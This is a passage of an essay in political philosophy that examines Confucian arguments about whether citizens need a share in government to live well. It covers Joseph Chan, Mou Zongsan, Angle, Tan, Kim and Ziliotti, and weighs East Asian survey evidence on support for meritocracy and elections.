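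Chan counts virtuous relationships as part of a good life. If a good relationship with one's rulers is valuable in itself, then someone who merely puts up with the government is missing something good, however well it treats him. So Chan gives politics some place in the good life. But a person can trust and sincerely support a government without any share in running it, just as a patient can have a good relationship with a doctor without practising medicine.

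A popular despot could also meet the condition of willing acceptance, but it would be hard to know whether he had. A patient can at least change doctors, but people who cannot refuse a ruler may praise him because they admire him or because they see no alternative, and after some years even they may not be sure which. A Confucian who takes willing acceptance seriously therefore has reason to want some regular way for people to withhold it.

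### Why Chan defends elections

Chan defines democracy as a system in which citizens have the right to take part in competitive elections that decide their government. According to the review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he defends it on instrumental grounds, because it does better than the alternatives at producing governments that serve the people, and on expressive grounds, because it lets people express their acceptance of those who govern.

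In *Institutional Structures and Idealism of Character*, the philosopher David Wong explains how Chan comes to support elections from a Confucian starting point. The early Confucians relied on rites, meaning ceremonies and rules of conduct, to bring flawed people closer to the ideal. Rites gave people concrete guidance and exposed them to praise and blame. But Chan thinks rites are unlikely to work on leaders who feel no shame, or in a society that has lost its trust and shared values. He turns instead to institutions, which also express values but can enforce their rules. For example, a university's rules should express the value of free inquiry, and the university can discipline those who break them.

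For Chan, elections have the same two sides. Their main purpose is to select public-spirited and trustworthy leaders, but they also let voters remove corrupt or incompetent ones and give politicians with mixed motives another reason to behave well. This part of the argument is close to Mill's case for representative government, but it does not concern how voting benefits the voter.

The expressive argument is more distinctively Confucian. Chan hopes for a relationship in which rulers commit themselves to governing with care and the people respond by endorsing them. Candidates make this commitment publicly when they ask for votes, and voters give or refuse the endorsement. Chan also cites *Analects* 3.7, where competitors in an archery contest bow and make way for one another. Wong enjoys something similar at his polling place, where candidates for local office come up to shake his hand, and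 he particularly likes meeting those he has already decided not to vote for.

In actual elections, people often vote to keep an enemy out rather than to endorse a leader they trust. Wong cites a 2014 survey by the Pew Research Center in which 27 per cent of Democrats and 36 per cent of Republicans regarded the other party as a threat to the nation's well-being. Bell uses this kind of hostility as an argument against holding competitive elections in China. Chan's expressive argument does not easily answer him, because it depends on how people treat one another during and after a campaign. Hostility weakens Chan's instrumental argument less, because voters who dislike both candidates can still dismiss the more corrupt one.

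Chan's position shows that the flourishing claim does not by itself count against democracy. A person can live well without serving on a jury and still have good reason to want juries for people accused of crimes. Similarly, voting may not improve someone's character, but he may live under a better government because he and his neighbours can vote. A Confucian meritocrat who wants to keep voters from choosing national leaders therefore needs a further argument, such as Bell's claim about the size of China or Bai's about the time political judgement requires.

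But Chan's support for elections is conditional in a way that Mill's is not. If unelected leaders served people better than elected ones over the long run, and the people sincerely accepted them, neither of Chan's conditions would give him a reason to object. Mill would still object because of the effect on citizens' characters.

### Good people and good citizens

Chan recognizes the flaws in how democracies work at present. Wong adds evidence from a study by the political scientist Martin Gilens, who compared American policy with the preferences of people at different income levels. When the richest tenth disagreed with other Americans, policy followed the preferences of the richest tenth. Problems like this lead Chan to write that "in the ultimate analysis it is people, not institutions, that count". One of his two main remedies is moral education for all citizens, in virtues such as trustworthiness,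 civility and a commitment to the common good.

Chan thinks civic education should be part of learning to live well, whereas many liberals would teach only the knowledge and critical skills that citizens need. His reason is that more people want to be good, or at least to look good, than want to be good citizens. He therefore expects that people who have already learned to care about others will carry out their public duties well, and he thinks this effect is stronger than the one Mill described, in which public duties teach people to care about others. Both effects could be real, but a government with limited money for civic education would spend it differently depending on which was stronger.

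Chan admits that his reasoning is circular. He turns to institutions because rites fail when people lack virtue, but institutions need virtuous people too. Wong thinks there is a way out, because even a divided society keeps some common values. Many Americans whose morality centres on individual rights also care a great deal about their relationships, and a school can build on that.

The circle also affects the common-life argument, because Chan relies on ordinary institutions to form people's characters, and those institutions can go wrong just as governments do. Wong's example is the university, where professors and administrators pursue patents and industry money and neglect basic research and the humanities. A student there takes part in a common life, but may learn from it that money comes first. This does not refute Chan's claim that people can grow morally outside politics, but they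 may not do so in the schools, firms and associations they actually have.

### A second chamber chosen for merit

Chan's other remedy is a second legislative chamber whose members are not popularly elected. He does not regard political equality as a moral principle, so he can consider giving some people more influence than others if everyone benefits. People who have seen the candidates at work would choose members for their demonstrated merit. Bell similarly relies on colleagues to judge virtue, and both methods have the same weakness, since colleagues may have favours to return.

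The chamber would revise and pass laws, but Chan thinks its most important function is moral education. Its members would be role models, and citizens who followed their debates would see how public-spirited people handle disagreement. This is a gentler version of the idea in the *Analects* that a ruler's virtue moves the people as wind bends grass. Mill also hoped that ordinary people would learn from better-educated ones, but by working beside them on a jury or parish council. It is doubtful that people learn much about judgement by watching others exercise it on a screen.

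Chan and Ziliotti disagree about how to classify this proposal. In *Merit, democracy, and the Confucian imagination*, Ziliotti (2025) defends calling Chan a Confucian meritocrat. Chan had objected that the label makes him sound hostile to democratic institutions, and he prefers "Confucian mixed-regime theorist". Ziliotti replies that she classifies theorists by whether they always give democratic selection priority in choosing lawmakers. Chan thinks some societies may have good reasons to give a selected chamber as much power as the elected one, or more, so he counts as a meritocrat by her definition. The definition is clear, but it groups Chan, who would keep competitive elections, with Bell, who opposes them for China's top leaders. Ziliotti acknowledges that Chan's model is less meritocratic than Bell's.

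Ziliotti had argued that a selected chamber would lack democratic legitimacy. Chan replies with the example of the British House of Lords, an unelected chamber whose status people dispute but which he thinks works well beside a more dysfunctional House of Commons. He suggests that members without an electoral mandate may work harder to prove their worth to the public. He also thinks the chamber's record gives little reason to fear that its members are too alike to notice what they are missing.

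Ziliotti answers that the comparison may only show how badly the Commons is doing. She notes that women made up 31 per cent of the Lords but 51 per cent of the population, and that 26 Church of England bishops had seats by right. She also cites a 2025 poll in which 60 per cent of the British public supported removing the hereditary peers and 79 per cent wanted to limit the prime minister's power to appoint new members. These figures are stronger evidence against the Lords than against Chan's proposal, because nobody chose the hereditary peers for merit and limiting the prime minister's power of appointment could bring the chamber closer to his design.

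The Lords is a doubtful model for another reason. It can delay most bills but not block them for good, and its members may behave modestly because they know the Commons can overrule them. Members of a chamber with equal power would have less reason to be modest, and voters would have more reason to resent them. Such resentment could damage the willing acceptance that Chan thinks authority requires.

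Chan is equally doubtful about Ziliotti's own proposal, in which randomly chosen party members would screen possible candidates for their ethical character. He points out that parties want to win, so they will support popular candidates over virtuous ones. Ziliotti replies that after the screening, a party could still choose the most popular of the candidates who passed. This would work if parties agreed to it, but a party that expected the screening to exclude its most popular candidate would have a strong reason to refuse.

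### Personal autonomy

Since the 1910s, critics such as Chen Duxiu have accused Confucianism of crushing the individual. Chan answers them in *Moral Autonomy, Civil Liberties, and Confucianism*, a 2002 article he later drew on for his book, by separating several meanings of autonomy. He finds two of them in the classics, where a person endorses morality willingly, and reflects on it and uses his own judgement. In two others, a person makes the moral law for himself, either through reason, as Immanuel Kant thought, or as a free expression of his will. Chan thinks these are incompatible with Confucianism, which grounds morality in human nature or Heaven.

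Chan's textual evidence includes Confucius's contempt for the "honest" man of the village, who behaves well only to please everybody. Chan explains that an act can be right without the person being good. Someone who saves a drowning child to win a reputation has done the right thing, but the rescue does not make him virtuous. Government by good example therefore cannot meet Chan's standard by itself. The subjects in the *Mencius* who move towards the good without knowing who leads them still have to make that goodness their own.

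Chan gives two reasons for reflecting on morality instead of just following good advice. Reflection makes a person's moral life his own, and it helps him avoid mistakes. He concedes that people would have less need to reflect if a moral expert could often tell them what to do. But he says sages are seldom around. Their teachings also cannot cover every situation, and they need intelligent interpretation when unclear.

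Personal autonomy is a different idea. It concerns how far people choose the course of their own lives, including their work, their religion and whom they marry. Traditional Confucianism had no such ideal, but Chan would add it, because people who live among many cultures and in quickly changing circumstances need independent judgement to live well. He calls this an internal revision, made for Confucian reasons. He treats personal autonomy as one value among several, which considerations of well-being or ethics can outweigh, and not as a right or as strictly necessary to a good life.

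The political theorist Yvonne Chiu thinks that Chan's model depends on personal autonomy more than he admits. In her most interesting argument, she asks what a Confucian democrat should do if voters freely choose a policy that really is bad for them. American Democrats often say that poor people who vote Republican do this, and Chiu mentions similar claims about working-class supporters of Hong Kong's 2014 protests, without saying that any of these claims are true.

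Chan wants the state to promote good lives, so he seems to have a reason to overrule the voters. Chiu considers several reasons not to. Letting people make mistakes might teach them to choose better, but voters feel the effects of their choices so indirectly that they may learn nothing. Public discussion might develop empathy and patience, but that leaves the question of whether a good process matters more than a good result. Mill can say that it does, because he cares so much about the character people develop by choosing. Chiu thinks a Confucian with an objective account of the good cannot say this so easily. She concludes that if such a Confucian still leaves people some room to harm themselves, he must see some value in their choosing for its own sake.

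The conclusion does not follow. Football players accept a referee's wrong decision because the game would collapse if anyone who was sure he was right could overrule the referee, not because they think the referee's preferences have special value. Chan can say the same about elections. Someone with the power to cancel foolish results could also cancel sensible ones that he disliked, and people would soon stop regarding the government as theirs to accept or refuse. Chiu mentions an argument of this kind, that respecting results keeps democracy stable and so protects people from oppression. She treats whatever freedom remains as evidence that choice has value in itself, but the need for stability could explain all of it.

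Chiu also argues from Chan's view of how Confucianism should spread. Chan calls himself a moderate perfectionist, meaning that he thinks the state may support particular goods such as family life and the arts but should not promote Confucianism as a complete doctrine. In a society with many religions and philosophies, people will then become Confucians only by choosing to. Chiu says this makes exercising autonomy both necessary and valuable in itself, because nothing else could lead a person to a sincere Confucian life. But her reason shows only that it is necessary as a means, not that it is valuable in itself.

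Chan uses internal revision to add personal autonomy to the good life because social conditions have changed, and someone could use the same method to add a share in power. Modern governments run schools, hospitals and pensions, and most citizens can read about how well they do it, so judging public affairs and acting on the judgement may have become part of living well, as choosing an occupation has. Chan could answer that choosing an occupation shapes most of a person's days, while casting one vote among millions changes almost nothing in that person's life. This is a good answer if voting is valuable because it gives people control over their own lives. If it is valuable because it teaches people to think about what strangers need, the small effect of one vote matters much less, and Chan has to show that people learn this just as well in the rest of their common life.

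## Confucian democrats on why citizens should share in government

Stephen Angle and Sor-hoon Tan argue, against Joseph Chan, that people cannot grow morally as they should without taking part in governing. Sungmoon Kim used to make a similar argument, but he now defends democracy on other grounds, as Elena Ziliotti does.

### Mou Zongsan on why a sage would bind himself by law

Angle built his argument on the work of Mou Zongsan (1909–1995), one of the New Confucians who wrote in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Mou wanted to know why a tradition so concerned with good government had never produced a democracy. His answer, as Jin explains it, was that Confucian ethics trains people to judge each situation by their own moral sense. In politics this leads to the sage-king, who looks after everyone by his own good judgement, rather than to laws, rights and elections, which apply no matter who is in power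 or how good he is.

Mou thought this was dangerous for Confucian reasons. Dongxian Jiang (2021), in *Defending Constitutional Democracy on Confucian Terms*, traces Mou's concern to the Neo-Confucians, philosophers who reshaped the tradition from about the eleventh century and held that nobody ever finishes becoming a sage. An emperor who thought he had finished could force his own idea of goodness on everyone, and his subjects would lose the chance to develop their characters.

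Mou's remedy was "self-restriction" (*ziwo kanxian*). For the sake of goodness, a good ruler accepts laws and rights that bind him even when he is sure he is right. An honest treasurer does something similar when he asks for an outside audit so that people can trust the accounts without having to trust him. Citizens have to restrict themselves too. They may vote for Confucian reasons, but they may not overturn the result because it offends Confucian morality.

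Mou's friend Xu Fuguan reached a similar conclusion with less metaphysics. He observed that in the old monarchy the ruler made the decisions, although only the people's interests could justify them. Confucians could urge the ruler to put his own opinions aside and listen to others, but no institution made him do it. Jin finds Xu's version more convincing than Mou's.

On the philosopher David Elstein's reading, Mou worried mainly that good government had always depended on the ruler's mercy. His argument has little to do with how voting affects the voter, and Jin finds no sign that he expected democracy to make citizens fully virtuous. Mou did think that democracy needs citizens who see themselves as political agents. According to *Jin on Mou's Confucian Democracy in Political Theory*, Mou took seriously the popular longing for a "superman" who rises above the rules, and hoped to replace it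 with a politics of the ordinary.

A meritocrat can accept most of this without accepting elections, since independent courts and a written constitution would also bind a ruler. Jin admits that Mou needed to explain more here, and suggests that Mou saw democracy, the rule of law and the modern state as belonging together because people without political power remain exposed to abuse by the elite. That is plausible, since courts depend on governments to obey their rulings. But it makes the vote a safeguard, as in Franz Mang's objection to Bell, and not a way of improving the voter's character.

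### Angle on full virtue

Angle extends Mou's argument about rulers to everyone. In Jin's summary, Confucians are committed to seeking full virtue, which people must realise in politics as well as in private. To realise it in politics, they need institutions that limit how anyone may impose his moral judgement on others, so the pursuit of virtue requires self-restriction. Ziliotti quotes Angle as writing that political institutions "often matter enormously" to moral development, and that Confucians must therefore "advocate participatory politics".

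The argument depends almost entirely on the claim that virtue needs a public side. Angle draws mostly on the Neo-Confucians to support it, because he thinks the classical texts treat the common people as a mass that reacts to its rulers. Wang Yangming (1472–1529) said that "the people filling the street are all sages", meaning that anyone determined enough could become one. That shared potential is the reason for opening the gentleman's public role to everyone.

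Jiang replies that the Neo-Confucians could open sagehood to everyone only because they had taken politics out of it. Wang compared sages to pieces of pure gold, with weight standing for a person's abilities, including political ones, and purity for a mind free of selfish desires. A one-ounce piece is as pure as one weighing ten thousand pounds, so a peasant's son who does his duty to his parents is on the way to sagehood without taking part in any political decision. Jiang adds that even in China today a person can be a good son or daughter, a loving parent, a trustworthy friend, a beloved teacher and a hard-working employee.

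This is a good objection to Angle's reading of Wang, but every role on Jiang's list involves people one already knows. Someone can fill them all and never learn to care whether a stranger gets a fair trial. Angle could also say that purity itself is at risk. A man who watches an official cheat his neighbour, and has learned that it is safest to look away, is not free of selfish desires. But to avoid learning that, he needs to be able to complain without fear, which is political participation without shared control, so the example doesn't show that he needs a vote.

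Dongxian Jiang also argues, more generally, that Angle cannot win an argument about which Confucianism is authentic. Jiang Qing and his followers, who want government by Confucian scholars, have their own sources, above all the *Gongyang Commentary*, which looks for Confucius's hidden political teaching in an ancient chronicle. Dongxian Jiang has no sympathy with their politics, but he thinks their reading is about as defensible as Angle's, and that democrats should argue directly that democracy would be good for the Chinese people. On the question of the good life, he is surely right, because whether people need a share in power to become good depends on facts about people, which no classic can settle.

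### Tan on growth through self-government

Sor-hoon Tan, a philosopher in Singapore, takes more from the American pragmatist John Dewey (1859–1952) than from the Neo-Confucians. Dewey saw democracy as a way of living together as well as a form of government, and thought people grow by working out shared problems with others. Confucians also think people develop through their relationships, and Tan combines the two ideas in *Confucian Democracy* (2003). On this view, a kind ruler who solves all his people's problems deprives them of the experience that would have helped them grow. Mill said something close to this about Colbert and the French manufacturers, though he admired individual energy, while the Deweyans care more about what people do together.

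Tan defends self-government for its results, not as an unconditional right. In a sentence that Ziliotti quotes, she writes that who should govern depends on who and what best serves the people's "material well-being and ethical growth". This is the service conception of authority again. It leads her to democracy only because she thinks nobody can achieve ethical growth on another person's behalf.

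Dewey's broad idea of democracy creates a problem for Tan's argument. If democracy is a way of life that people can practise in schools, workshops and neighbourhoods, then Chan can accept the whole account of growth without accepting the need for a parliament. Members of a workers' cooperative probably get more practice in deciding things together than they do from a general election. Tan could answer that small groups decide only what the government leaves to them. Parents who run a village school learn less if the national government sets the budget, the lessons and the teachers' pay. That is true, but it is a reason to give local groups more to decide, which Bai also wants.

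Some followers of the Deweyan approach still accept a role for meritocracy. Kim points out that David Hall and Roger Ames, who pioneered the approach in Confucian studies, condone political meritocracy despite their strong commitment to universal participation. Tan also finds a limited place for leaders chosen on merit. She borrows the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between questions whose right answer depends on what people want, such as whether to build a road or a sports centre, and questions whose answer does not, such as whether employers may discriminate by race. In her view, bodies selected for merit could decide the second kind, much as constitutional courts do now, and act as "conscientious stewards".

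Ziliotti doubts that anyone can draw this line. Whether to do something about climate change may not depend on what voters want, but how much to spend on it partly does. Tan's proposal is also in tension with her own argument, because she would hand stewards many of the moral questions, which would give citizens the best practice in thinking about what they owe one another.

### Kim on turning subjects into citizens

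Kim's *To Become a Confucian Democratic Citizen* (2012) criticises the meritocrats Bell, Bai and Chan for concentrating on the "governability" of the people and neglecting their "transformability". Kim thinks they kept the Confucian ideal of virtuous rulers but lost interest in what the people might become. His objection has a strong Confucian basis, since the early Confucians thought that a good government changes its people's characters.

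Kim also thinks that people in a modern East Asian country can improve morally by dealing with one another in public, rather than by responding to a good ruler as in the classics. There, members of different moral communities learn a civility that owes much to Confucian ritual. Mencius praised King Wen for putting widows, widowers, orphans and the childless old first. Kim thinks that poor and badly treated people today are more likely to get such benevolent government by contesting injustice themselves than by waiting for an elite to notice them.

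Kim also disputes how meritocrats read the texts. Bai bases his division of labour on Mencius's argument with the follower of Xu Xing, but Kim thinks Mencius was explaining how serious a ruler's work is, not dividing society into two classes. Meritocrats also cite Confucius's low opinion of people who do not learn. Kim replies that Confucius was criticizing people who refuse to learn, not commoners, since one of those he considered hopeless was his own student Zai Wo.

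Kim's account of civil society is attractive, but Chan could adopt nearly all of it. Unions, protest marches and neighbourhood campaigns don't require a vote, and Bai would protect the freedoms they depend on. In South Korea and Taiwan, citizens campaigned against authoritarian governments before they could choose their national leaders in free elections. Many of them became active and courageous citizens by demanding a real share in power that they did not yet have. This supports Kim's belief that ordinary people can change a great deal, but it counts against the idea that they must share control first. It also suggests that people who have changed in this way will not be satisfied for long with only being consulted.

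In *Public Reason Confucianism* (2016), Kim asks meritocrats why they would keep an elected house at all if only good results matter and selected leaders are better at producing them. He also asks how they can justify giving those leaders special power if voters are needed to keep them in check. Bai and Chan have a fair answer. Courts use both judges and juries because they are good at different things, and a constitution can likewise use voters to expose bad government and a selected chamber to think about the distant future. At this point Kim held that people have a right to take part because each citizen has a dignity that others must respect. That is a claim about how a government should treat people, and it could be true even if taking part did not improve their characters.

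### What Kim conceded in 2018

In *Democracy After Virtue* (2018), Kim shifts his argument away from character. He allows that people may grow best in non-political associations, without claiming that they do, and he no longer wants the case for democracy to depend on where people grow best.

His new case starts from the disagreement among people in modern East Asia about religion, family and the position of women. Many of them, especially women, reject parts of the Confucian inheritance. A country that picks leaders for their virtue therefore has to decide whose idea of virtue counts. Elections let people choose leaders without first agreeing on who is virtuous. Confucian values may still shape the law, but only when citizens adopt them by fair procedures, an approach that a reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls "perfectionism from below".

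Other institutions can settle disagreements too, including courts, civil services and dominant parties. The reviewer describes a case from Singapore, where the government proposed a law that would let elderly parents sue adult children who neglected them. After the public objected, the government changed the law so that families could resolve these disputes through private mediation. The same party has governed Singapore since independence, so a meritocrat could cite this as evidence that able leaders can handle moral conflict by listening. Kim could reply that Singapore's leaders face elections and had votes to lose, and one case is not enough to show which explanation is right.

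The reviewer's main criticism is that Kim bases his theory on the facts of East Asian societies but describes none of their civic cultures in detail. Kim attributes the arrival of democracy in South Korea and Taiwan to its usefulness in managing conflict, and leaves out their alliance with the United States against China. This is a serious weakness in an argument that depends on what democracy has done for particular countries. It weakens Kim's reasoning about virtue less, because we can see without empirical evidence that people who disagree about the good life will disagree about who is good.

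Kim makes a large concession by no longer insisting that moral self-cultivation requires a share in power. Self-cultivation was the part of the Confucian good life that seemed most likely to require one. Kim's remaining argument is about the kind of government under which people of different convictions can live decently together. A woman who refuses the family role that Confucian custom assigns to her may well live better in Kim's democracy than under officials selected for Confucian virtue, but she would do so even if she never voted, as long as enough other people did. Kim's defence of democracy is therefore compatible with the flourishing claim.

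Kim expects citizens who first accept democracy because it works to value it eventually for its own sake. If he is right, people who have had a say in government for two or three generations would lose something they care about if a better-qualified government, even one that treated them well, took it away. People who had never had a say might not lose anything comparable. The claim that a good life requires a share in ruling might then be true only of some peoples, depending on their history.

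### Ziliotti's argument from knowledge

Ziliotti starts from Kim's concession and considers what democracy can do for the rest of people's well-being. She argues that a Confucian government has to provide for future generations as well as the living. This requires good answers to complicated problems, and the knowledge needed to find them is scattered unevenly among millions of people. Her example is immigration. A policy meant to help newcomers become part of society has to take account of what the existing population expects and fears, and officials cannot work this out by themselves.

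Ziliotti prefers a view in which journalists and public discussion bring problems to light, experts rule out policies that ignore the facts, and elections end the debate and make representatives take the public seriously. She prefers this to the political theorist Hélène Landemore's argument that the many, deliberating together, are wiser than the few, and she does not claim that voters are cleverer than experts. On Ziliotti's view, an ill-informed voter is a less serious problem. Most voters rely on newspapers, parties and people they trust, and when these sources fail, she would repair them before taking away anyone's vote.

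Confucian critics such as Jiang Qing object that voters will neglect future generations. In reply, Ziliotti cites the 2019 climate strikes, in which millions of people in 185 countries demanded stronger policies. The strikes show that many citizens care about the future, but they are weaker evidence of how a majority would vote on a policy that raises petrol prices.

Meritocrats have a better reply, which Ziliotti states fairly. Good leaders would consult widely, as meritocrats usually promise, and then decide for themselves which information matters most. If consultation can collect what people know, a government doesn't need elections to get that knowledge.

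Ziliotti answers that leaders who keep the final say may stop listening. Elections give them a reason to pay attention and also provide feedback, because voters can remove a government whose policies have failed. Bai unintentionally supports her argument by accepting that ordinary people can tell whether they are satisfied with their government, which is all this feedback requires. Since Bai would already give them an elected house, her argument against him supports, at most, making that house the stronger one. It is a stronger objection to Bell, who leaves voters only a rare referendum on the whole system.

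Ziliotti also borrows the political theorist Udit Bhatia's idea of "epistemic avoidance", the tendency of privileged people to avoid information that would undermine their view of themselves as good. Leaders selected for their virtue would have an especially flattering self-image to protect. Ziliotti thinks that recruiting leaders from poor families would not solve the problem, since people who rise in society soon adopt the outlook of their new class. Her evidence for this is thin. One study she cites concerns the effects of wearing high-status clothes, which is a weak basis for predicting how a minister born in a poor village will treat villagers thirty years later.

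Avoidance happens in democracies too. Elected politicians also tend to be well off, and Gilens's finding that American policy followed the preferences of the richest tenth suggests that elections do not always make them listen to anyone else. But in a democracy, an opposition party can gain from a neglected group's votes. How much this helps the group depends on its size and on whether any party wants its support.

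The argument from knowledge does not refute the flourishing claim either. But if the argument succeeds, a people without a share in power will probably have worse schools, wages and hospitals than they could have had, which is a strong Confucian reason to give them a share. The argument also rests on the limits of human leaders, so it might not apply to a superintelligence, an AI system far more able than any human or human institution.

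### How much active citizenship asks

Kim no longer bases democracy on moral growth, but he still wants citizens to be active. His *A Confucian theory of power* (2026) treats power as a form of responsibility. The liability that comes with power supports what he calls "responsibility meritocracy", and the active side of power supports "Confucian active citizenship", which he thinks East Asian societies need because injustice there is increasingly structural. *New Book*, an announcement on the blog Warp, Weft, and Way, lists responses by Tan, David Wong and others, and a chapter in which Angle asks whether this kind of citizenship is too demanding.

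In a 2022 article summarised in *Angle on Confucian Leadership & Confucian Democracy*, Angle argues that modern Confucians should replace "mass-based authoritarianism" with "person-based democracy". He also argues that such a democracy still needs leaders who inspire people, much as the Confucian tradition hoped they would. Angle has a forthcoming article on "Confucian Nei-Wai Citizenship", whose title includes the Chinese words for "inner" and "outer".

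The worry that political participation demands too much challenges the core of the argument from virtue. A woman who works all day and spends her evenings nursing two sick parents has no time for public meetings. A theory that calls her character incomplete for that reason would be hard to defend, especially to a Confucian. Kim's 2012 article adopts a more modest standard from the American political theorist Benjamin Barber, under which citizens should take part "at least some of the time in at least some public affairs". Most people could manage that over a lifetime, for example by serving on a jury or a school board when their parents or children need them less.

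But the less a theory asks of citizens, the harder it is to believe that their characters depend on it. Voting takes a few minutes every few years, and Mill himself thought it taught people much less than serving in local office. A theory could require only the opportunity to take part, but then the woman nursing her parents would live no worse if the government quietly withdrew an opportunity she was never going to use. Angle and Kim could say that she would still be worse off, because her government would have told her that public decisions were none of her business. This is a reasonable reply, but it concerns the respect she is owed rather than whether she needs politics to become good.

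## What surveys and local experiments in East Asia show

Angle and Chan disagree partly about what makes ordinary people grow morally, which is a factual question. Most of the evidence from East Asia is about the kind of government people say they want. Meritocrats often cite surveys in which East Asians put good results ahead of democratic procedure, as Bell did in his reply to Jia Peitao. The main source is the Asian Barometer, a series of national surveys that began in 2001 and covers both democracies and one-party states.

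### Democracy as rule by guardians

In repeated surveys, most people in China say they favour democracy and also say they trust a government that holds no competitive national elections. Lu and Shi (2014), in *The battle of ideas and discourses before democratic transition*, explain this by arguing that many people take "democracy" to mean government by guardians, able and virtuous leaders who listen to the people and look after them but make the decisions themselves. They trace this idea to Leninism and to *minben*, the Confucian doctrine that the people are the basis of the state.

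In 2008 interviewers read five pairs of statements to a national sample of 5,098 people in mainland China and asked which statement in each pair mattered more to democratic politics. Three pairs contrasted a democratic procedure with a considerate government, and in each most respondents chose the considerate government. Eleven per cent chose the freedom to criticise the government, while 73 per cent chose a government that pays close attention to people's opinions. Ten per cent chose majority rule by popular vote, and 72 per cent chose a government that considers the majority's interest. Eleven per cent chose competition for power among several organisations, and 59 per cent chose a government that listens to other organisations' suggestions.

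Respondents were much more evenly divided on the two pairs about choosing leaders. In one, 37 per cent chose fair and regular elections and 46 per cent chose a government that considers people's interests. In the other, 38 per cent chose electing leaders by the number of votes and 39 per cent chose appointing them for their ability and character.

Bell proposes something close to appointment for ability and character at the top of government, so a tie on this question gives him little support. Lu and Shi found that answers to it correlated only weakly with answers to the other four questions, and they left it out of their main analysis. Their guardianship score is therefore a poor measure of whether someone wants appointed leaders.

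The other questions have a different weakness, because they make people choose between a means, such as free speech, and the result it is supposed to bring, such as a government that pays attention. A Dane might reasonably choose the result too and still vote. Shi and Lu, in *The Meanings of Democracy*, had earlier studied how people described democracy. Just under 20 per cent did so in *minben* terms, according to a summary in the Wilson Quarterly (2011). Far more people seem to accept the guardians' version of democracy when an interviewer offers it than think of it themselves.

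### China beside Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan and South Korea are the natural comparison because they have both a Confucian heritage and elected governments. Shin (2011), in *Confucianism and Democratization in East Asia*, used surveys from 2005 to 2008 to measure attachment to "paternalistic meritocracy", or benevolent rule by a moral elite. According to *Confucius and Ballot Box*, a Foreign Affairs review by a member of the Asian Barometer's steering committee, Shin built this scale from four statements. Two compare the government to a parent or the head of a family. The third is that people can let morally upright leaders decide everything, and the fourth is "If possible, I don't want to get involved in political matters."

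People might agree with that last statement because they trust their rulers, are tired after work, or have learned that politics is dangerous. Mill would call some of this stunting, but agreement for any of these reasons raises a country's score for paternalistic meritocracy.

Among the six societies that Shin counts as Confucian, people in China, Singapore and Vietnam were the most attached to paternalistic meritocracy, and people in Japan and Taiwan the least. But the attitude was less common in those six than in Indonesia, Malaysia, Mongolia, the Philippines and Thailand, so it is hard to present as a distinctively Confucian preference. The reviewer thinks it may be part of traditional values in general, which weaken as people move to cities and get more schooling.

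Shin (2016), in *Western Theories versus East Asian Realities*, avoids the word "democracy" because people tend to approve of democracy whatever they think it means. He sorts respondents in the 2010–11 Asian Barometer by their answers to a series of choices. He counts those who preferred leaders chosen for virtue and capability "even without election" as supporters of meritocracy, and those who preferred elected leaders but wanted one party to represent everybody as supporters of a one-party state.

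The remaining respondents wanted several parties to compete. Shin counts them as democrats only if they also thought that the government is the people's employee and that leaders should do what voters want. If they preferred a government that acts like a parent, or leaders who follow their own judgment, he counts them as supporters of a hybrid system.

| Percentage of respondents, 2010–11 | China | Taiwan | South Korea |
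|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer elected leaders to leaders chosen for virtue and capability | 73 | 84 | 85 |
| Prefer government as the people's employee to government as a parent | 53 | 70 | 42 |
| Prefer leaders who do what voters want to leaders who do what they think best | 52 | 37 | 52 |
| Support meritocracy | 23 | 15 | 14 |
| Support a one-party state | 42 | 9 | 10 |
| Support a hybrid system | 8 | 41 | 39 |
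| Support democracy, liberal or not | 8 | 21 | 16 |

These figures come from Shin's tables. His text gives different figures for some answers. For example, it gives 63 per cent in China for elected leaders, but the table's 73 per cent fits better with the 23 per cent he then counts as supporters of meritocracy.

On either figure, most Chinese respondents preferred elected leaders, and fewer than a quarter wanted leaders chosen for merit without an election. This weakens the argument of meritocrats who appeal to Chinese opinion. But the largest group favoured elections under a single party, so the result does not mean that most people wanted a choice of parties. Some respondents may have been thinking of the village elections they already had.

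The Taiwanese and South Korean figures are less of a problem for defenders of democracy than they seem. Shin classifies only about a fifth of Taiwanese respondents as democrats, but many of the others wanted both competitive elections and leaders who use their own judgement. Mill also thought that voters should generally let representatives use their own judgement, and Shin's criteria would probably make him a supporter of a hybrid system.

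The 2010–11 figures are about fifteen years old. The Asian Barometer has since completed a fifth wave, covered in *How Asians View Democratic Legitimacy*, where Lu and Le Bao again examine how people understand democracy and Shin again examines which systems they prefer. Pew Research Center's *Many adults in East and Southeast Asia support free speech* reports that 83 per cent of adults in both South Korea and Taiwan said in 2023 that people who disagree with the government should be able to criticise it publicly. This result is not comparable with the 11 per cent who chose free speech in China in 2008, because Pew did not make people choose between free speech and an attentive government.

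### Wanting what one is used to

Even if most people in China prefer guardians, their government may have produced that preference. People can stop wanting a say in government when they have no hope of getting one, which philosophers call an adaptive preference. Rulers can encourage this through schools and newspapers, and Lu and Shi conclude that the Communist Party has done so successfully.

Lu and Shi's data support this less firmly than they suggest. Better-educated people were slightly more likely to hold the guardianship view, but the effect meets only the loosest of the usual thresholds for statistical significance. Following political news had no direct effect. It was weakly associated with collectivist attitudes, such as thinking that individuals should give up their interests for the nation's, and people with those attitudes were more likely to favour guardianship. People born before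 1950 held the guardianship view more strongly than those born since 1980. Lu and Shi attribute this to the older group's more Confucian upbringing, which did not originate with the party.

Shin's comparison of countries provides better evidence that governments shape what people value. Among people of the same age, sex, education and income, those living in a democracy were significantly less likely to hold traditional values. Living in a democracy had a larger effect than modernization. Mill would welcome this as a sign that self-government makes people less submissive, but people who defer less to their elders do not necessarily care more about strangers.

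The objection about adaptation also applies to democracies. If the contentment of Chinese citizens proves little because their government taught it to them, the attachment of Taiwanese citizens to elections may prove little for the same reason. Older people in Taiwan and South Korea can judge better because they have lived under both kinds of government. In *Utilitarianism*, Mill proposed that the better of two pleasures is the one that people who know both prefer. Elections do well by a similar test, since support for authoritarian alternatives in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan ranged from 4 to 17 per cent in the surveys Shin used. But people may prefer elections for protection from generals and policemen, and Chan could welcome that preference without changing his mind about moral growth.

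Some people may also have hidden their views. Lu and Shi checked who had avoided the questions about how democratic China is and found that people who answered "don't know" seemed to lack political knowledge more than to be wary, though they admit that they cannot rule out false answers. Their check could detect nervous people who refused to answer but not those who gave the safe answer. Thirty per cent had no opinion on whether several organisations should compete for power, more than for any other pair. Caution or unfamiliarity could explain this.

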